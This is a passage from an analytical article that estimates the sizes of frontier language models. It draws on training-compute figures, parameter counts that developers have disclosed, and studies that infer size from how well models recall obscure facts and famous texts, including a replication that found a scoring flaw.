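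That is a good reason to doubt that inference costs explain small training runs. They could still explain why companies serve small models, because a company that distils a large model also ends up serving a small one. Both explanations can be right, since the 2024 article was about the size of the models on sale and the 2025 article was about the compute used to train them.

The compute discussed here also covers only the final training run. Epoch AI put OpenAI's total spending on research and development compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. It thought GPT-5 had probably cost more to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

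That autumn, You told Transformer that the supply of chips also limited training runs. Another hundredfold increase in training compute, from GPT-4 to GPT-5, would have required around 10²⁷ FLOP. OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, You estimated, and such a run would need at least 200,000, probably more. Using about half the company's chips for three months "would be pretty irresponsible", You said, because OpenAI also needed them for users and experiments. A hundredfold increase every two years requires computing capacity to grow tenfold each year, which You called unrealistic. A hundredfold increase every three years, which requires roughly fivefold annual growth, might be feasible. You did not expect a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027.

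### GPT-6 and the models of 2026

Epoch AI expected the lull to be short. It cited an estimate that post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at a hundredth of pretraining compute would match it in eight months. After that, tripling post-training would take about as much extra compute as tripling pretraining. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6's training run to be far bigger than GPT-5's, and probably bigger than GPT-4.5's, although shortages of good data or training tasks could hinder this.

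OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (3 September 2026), mentions "big bets across pre-training" and other stages. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model's training as the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. According to 吕 (2026), in *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*, OpenAI's Aidan Clark said the company used the GPUs for pretraining at its Stargate data centre in Texas.

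These were Nvidia's Blackwell chips, each of which can do about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 of them perform about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day. They would pass the middle estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute in 30 days and the high one in 65. OpenAI has not said how long the run took, but frontier runs usually last months, so Epoch AI's forecast about GPT-6 was very likely right. A run of 116 days would have reached 10²⁷ FLOP, earlier than You expected.

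Epoch AI has written mainly about GPT-6 Astra's capabilities. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model scored 166 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, two points above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page lists ten publications between 4 November and 3 December 2026, and none is about GPT-6's training compute or the 2024 size forecasts.

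GPT-6 Astra's size is only rumoured. Before the launch, 新智元's *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布* repeated a social media claim that the model has about 10 trillion parameters. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the model as "lightly looped". A looped model sends each token through some of its layers more than once, so it does more arithmetic per token than its parameter count would suggest. This makes compute an even poorer guide to size here than it was for GPT-4.5.

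Anthropic seems to have kept getting strong results from smaller runs. In December 2026, its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). That is less than five times the training compute of GPT-4 and below even the low estimate for GPT-4.5. In the comments on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that McCandlish said only "most", so Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. The statement also gives some reason to doubt Epoch AI's projection that about 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027.

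McCandlish's limit does little to constrain a model's total size. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, it allows about 900 billion active parameters, and a mixture-of-experts model with that many could have several trillion parameters in total.

### Sizes that companies have disclosed

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have published no parameter counts for their flagship models of 2025 and 2026. Grok is the exception among the leading closed models. Musk said in November 2025 that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were based on a model with 3 trillion parameters. Developers of open-weight models routinely publish their sizes. For the 2026 models, the table uses DemandSphere's *Enterprise Pricing*, a guide for companies buying AI that gives only a rough size class.

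| Model | Date | First half of 2025 | Total parameters | Active parameters | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | Yes | 671 billion | 37 billion | Published by DeepSeek |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | Yes | 3 trillion | Undisclosed | Musk's statement |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | Yes | 400 billion | 17 billion | Published by Meta |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | April 2025 (announced, not released) | Yes | Nearly 2 trillion | 288 billion | Published by Meta |
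| Qwen3-235B-A22B | April 2025 | Yes | 235 billion | 22 billion | Published by Alibaba |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | No | 1 trillion | 32 billion | Published by Moonshot |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | No | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | Published by OpenAI |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | No | 675 billion | 41 billion | Published by Mistral |
| DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.7, GLM-5.2 | 2026 | No | About 1 trillion | Not given | DemandSphere |

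Of the models from the first half of 2025, only Grok 3 and Behemoth exceed GPT-4's leaked count of 1.8 trillion parameters, and Behemoth was still in training when Meta announced it. Grok 3's size also grew much less than its training compute. Epoch AI estimates that it took 22 times as much compute to train as GPT-4, but by Musk's figure it has only 1.7 times as many parameters.

By 2026 the leading open-weight models had about a trillion total parameters, up from 70 billion and 123 billion for Erdil's two best examples in December 2024. Both of those earlier models were dense, however, whereas Kimi K2 has only 32 billion active parameters, fewer than half as many as the smaller of the two.

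## Estimating model size from what models remember

A third way to estimate a model's size is to test it on obscure facts, since a larger model can store more of them. This method requires no assumptions about chips or prices. In the broadest test of this kind, GPT-4o recalled almost as much as GPT-4. That is hard to reconcile with Erdil's estimate that GPT-4o was eight or nine times smaller, but the method is too imprecise to rule the estimate out.

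### How recall indicates size

To recall a fact it can't work out, such as the year a small museum opened, a model must have stored it in its parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) builds a test on this idea. Picking out one year between 1500 and 2025 takes about 9 bits, and earlier experiments suggest that models store 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. The number of such facts a model recalls therefore sets a minimum on its size.

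Reasoning tests would not work for estimating model size, because developers keep finding ways to make small models reason better. Among open-weight models of the same size, scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, rose by about 2 points a month, while recall of rare facts did not measurably improve.

Li, chief scientist at the start-up Pine AI, compiled 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. The easy ones came mostly from GPT-5, and the hard ones are about entries in the public database Wikidata or the work of little-known computer scientists. A question's tier depends on which of six increasingly capable reference models can answer it. For example, a question belongs in the fourth tier if a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters answers it correctly and one with 32 billion does not. The first tier includes a question about the capital of Norway. The seventh tier,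 made up of questions that none of the reference models could answer, includes one about which body of water the Bolshaya Khopa, a river in northern Russia, flows into.

A model's score is its share of correct answers, averaged over the tiers. Li fitted a line to the scores of 93 open-weight models, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters:

$$\text{score} = 0.242 + 0.159 \times \log_{10} N$$

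Here N is the total number of parameters in billions. Each tenfold increase in size adds about 15.9 percentage points to the score, and size accounts for 91% of the variation (R² = 0.910). For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predict the score better than active parameters do, so the test measures total size, which is also what Erdil estimated.

The size of a closed model can be estimated by reading the line backwards, from how much the model remembers to its size. Li checked this method by leaving out each open-weight model in turn and predicting its size from the others. The typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.48, but 28% were off by more than a factor of 2 and 14% by more than a factor of 3. The 90% prediction interval runs from the estimate divided by 3.2 to the estimate multiplied by 3.2. Estimates above a trillion parameters are even less certain, because very few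 open-weight models are that large.

The table gives results for some closed models. The study lists only scores for GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, so their sizes here come from applying the formula to those scores.

| Model | Score | Estimated total parameters | 90% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 68.6% | 620 billion | 190 billion to 2.0 trillion |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72.2% | 1.0 trillion | 330 billion to 3.3 trillion |
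| GPT-4o | 65.4% | 390 billion | 120 billion to 1.2 trillion |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.2% | 2.2 trillion | 680 billion to 6.9 trillion |
| GPT-5 (with reasoning) | 76.5% | 2.0 trillion | 610 billion to 6.3 trillion |
| Grok 3 | 76.8% | 2.1 trillion | 640 billion to 6.6 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.5% | 3.5 trillion | 1.1 to 11.2 trillion |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion |

Grok 3 is one of the few closed models whose estimate can be checked, because Musk gave its size as 3 trillion parameters. The estimate is about 30% lower. The estimate for GPT-4 is only a third of the leaked 1.8 trillion, though that figure falls inside the interval. Every interval in the table starts below 1.8 trillion, so none of these results alone shows that a model is larger than GPT-4.

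Neither GPT-4.5 nor Claude 3.5 Sonnet is among the 201 models in the study. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the successor to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 72.6%, which implies about 1.1 trillion parameters, with an interval from 350 billion to 3.5 trillion. Erdil's guess of 400 billion for Claude 3.5 Sonnet would fall just inside that interval.

### How scoring changed the estimates

The first version of the study estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters and GPT-4o had 720 billion. Its scoring deducted a point for each wrong answer to discourage guessing. Benjamin and Lawrence reran the study's code for a post on the online forum LessWrong and found that it raised every negative score to zero, although according to the paper, a model's score in a tier could fall below zero.

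The floor at zero mattered because small models guess a lot on hard questions. It raised the overall score of models with under a billion parameters from about −0.39 to about 0.05, but raised the score of models above 500 billion parameters only from 0.51 to 0.57. This made the line flatter, and on a flatter line the same lead in score implies a much larger model.

Benjamin and Lawrence also removed 131 questions that were ambiguous or had wrong answers. About a quarter of the questions on computer scientists used a name that several researchers share. Another question asked which country Cape Simpson is in. Its listed answer was "Greenland", but Alaska and Antarctica each have a Cape Simpson too.

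With both changes, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with an interval from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion. Benjamin and Lawrence took the drop as evidence that the method depends too heavily on scoring choices, and did not offer 1.5 trillion as the model's likely size. They did confirm that recall rises steadily with size among open-weight models, and that total parameters are a modestly better predictor than active parameters for mixture-of-experts models. The typical error was a factor of 1.49 with total parameters and 1.69 with active ones.

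In response, Li stopped deducting points for wrong answers, so no score can be negative and the floor has no effect. The revised study also drops 89 ambiguous or wrong questions and gives intervals for its main estimates. It estimates that GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion parameters, which is half the original estimate and three times the replication's.

Li defends the new scoring by arguing that it leaves nothing to adjust. But the line fits the open-weight models about equally well with any deduction from zero to two points (R² between 0.91 and 0.94, with the floor in place), so the fit is little reason to prefer the new scoring. The choice matters far more for closed models. Without a deduction, GPT-4.1 is estimated at 2.2 trillion parameters, four times as many as Claude Opus 4.7 at 538 billion. With a two-point deduction, the estimate for GPT-4.1 falls to 1.3 trillion and the estimate for Opus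 4.7 rises to 1.5 trillion.

### Why refusals lower the estimates

These two models switch order because GPT-4.1 nearly always guesses when it lacks an answer, while Claude models often decline to answer. Under the revised scoring, a refusal gets no credit, even if the model has stored the fact, but a guess is sometimes right.

Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%, over 21 points below the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The formula converts these scores to estimates of 49 billion parameters for Sonnet 4 and 1.1 trillion for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the fifth-tier questions, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused only 15%. Li attributes most of the gap to refusals, but concedes that nobody can directly measure what a model knows when it refuses to answer.

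DeepSeek V4 Pro is stronger evidence, because its size is public and the study tested it in two modes. When it reasoned before answering, it scored 77.3%, which implies 2.2 trillion parameters. Without reasoning, it scored 60.1%, which implies 181 billion. It actually has 1.6 trillion. In the fifth tier, the model without reasoning scored 34% and answered only 2% of the questions wrongly, so it must have declined most of the others. For a model that refuses often, the estimate is best read as a lower bound.

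### GPT-4 compared with GPT-4o

The test bears directly on Erdil's claim, because it covers both GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Their scores differ by 3.2 points, and the formula converts this into a ratio of sizes:

$$\frac{N_{\text{GPT-4}}}{N_{\text{GPT-4o}}} = 10^{(0.686 - 0.654)/0.159} \approx 1.6$$

Erdil's figures imply a ratio of 8 or 9.

Each size estimate could be off by a factor of 3.2, or 0.505 on the logarithmic scale. If the two errors are independent, the error in the ratio of GPT-4's size to GPT-4o's is √2 times as large on that scale, or 0.714, which is a factor of 5.2. The 90% range for the ratio then runs from 0.3, with GPT-4o about three times *larger* than GPT-4, to 8.2. A ratio of 8 is barely inside this range, and 9 is just outside. If GPT-4o has 400 billion parameters, the top of Erdil's range, the ratio is 4.5, which is well inside.

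For Erdil's central figures to be right, GPT-4 must be about three times as large as its score suggests and GPT-4o about half as large. The method often makes errors of either size, but here it would have to make both, in opposite directions. That seems less likely for two models from one company, which probably trained them on much of the same text. Their errors would tend to go in the same direction and partly cancel out, which would narrow the range.

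Allowing for refusals strengthens the case against a large reduction. In the fifth tier, GPT-4o scored 56% and answered 2% of the questions wrongly, while GPT-4 scored 67% and answered 9% wrongly. So GPT-4o declined perhaps 40% of the questions and GPT-4 about a quarter, and GPT-4o may know more than its score shows. If each wrong answer loses a point, the two models tie at about 59%.

On the other hand, GPT-4o came out 14 months after GPT-4, and OpenAI may have learned to store more facts in fewer parameters. Li found no clear trend like this among open-weight models. Even at the top of the study's 95% confidence interval, 14 months would add less than 5 points, which would raise the ratio to about 3. Individual models can be much further from the line. Step-3.5-Flash, from the Chinese company StepFun, has 197 billion parameters and scored 66.0% with reasoning, slightly more than GPT-4o.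 DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion and scored 74.8%, well above GPT-4. A model of the size Erdil proposed can therefore recall as much as GPT-4o does, although OpenAI would have had to build one by early 2024.

The result also depends on the version of GPT-4. GPT-4 Turbo scored 6.8 points more than GPT-4o, which implies a ratio of 2.7 and a range that extends to about 14. Some of Turbo's lead may come from lucky guesses, since it answered 53% of the sixth-tier questions incorrectly, compared with 15% for GPT-4o.

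Recall scores alone can't establish that GPT-4o was smaller than GPT-4. GPT-4o's higher speed and lower price are better evidence that it was, and the recall scores suggest that the reduction was smaller than Erdil's central estimate.

The same calculation gives stronger evidence of growth for later models. GPT-5.5 scored 14 points higher than GPT-4, which implies that it is 7.6 times as large, with a range from 1.5 to 39. GPT-5 is estimated to be about 3 times as large as GPT-4, but the range starts at 0.6, so it could also be smaller.

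### Lower bounds from famous texts

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, May 2026) tested memory of well-known texts instead of obscure facts. It used 37 works that almost every developer's training data contains, including *Hamlet*, the Bible and *Alice in Wonderland*. Each model was given fragments of 4 to 24 tokens and had to supply the next word, which larger models did more accurately. Four recent, obscure texts showed how well each model could guess words it had not memorised.

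This produced 444 accuracy figures for each model. Nikolić combined them into a single index and fitted a curve relating it to size for 19 dense open-weight models, with 8 to 405 billion parameters. When Nikolić left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the others, every prediction was within a factor of 2 of the true size. Nikolić therefore uses half the predicted size as a lower bound. If a closed model predicts the texts significantly better than a dense model of known size, it is probably larger, so the dense model's size gives a second lower bound. The study reports whichever bound is higher.

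The lower bound is 111 billion parameters for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the size of the largest dense model that each clearly beat. It is also 111 billion for GPT-5.4, 405 billion for Claude Sonnet 4 and 433 billion for Claude Opus 4.6. The bound for Sonnet 4 is eight times the 49 billion that its factual recall implied, which supports the view that refusals lowered its score. The study did not test GPT-4, GPT-4.5 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

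A model with a low bound can still be large. A mixture-of-experts model uses only its active parameters on each word, so it may predict text no better than a much smaller dense model. Nikolić also tested 16 open-weight mixture-of-experts models. All the bounds were correct, but they ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, which has a trillion parameters, received the same bound as GPT-4o, 111 billion. The result for GPT-4o therefore rules out only the very bottom of Erdil's range of 100 to 400 billion, and the same bound would also be correct for a model as large as GPT-4.

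On the fitted curve behind the bound, GPT-4o performs like a dense model with 139 billion parameters. The 16 mixture-of-experts models were between 0.6 and 5 times as large as the curve predicted. The same range would put GPT-4o at roughly 80 to 700 billion parameters, which is consistent with Erdil's estimate and well below 1.8 trillion. But Nikolić warns that no reliable multiplier converts these predictions to true sizes, and a developer could lower its models' scores by training them not to recite books.
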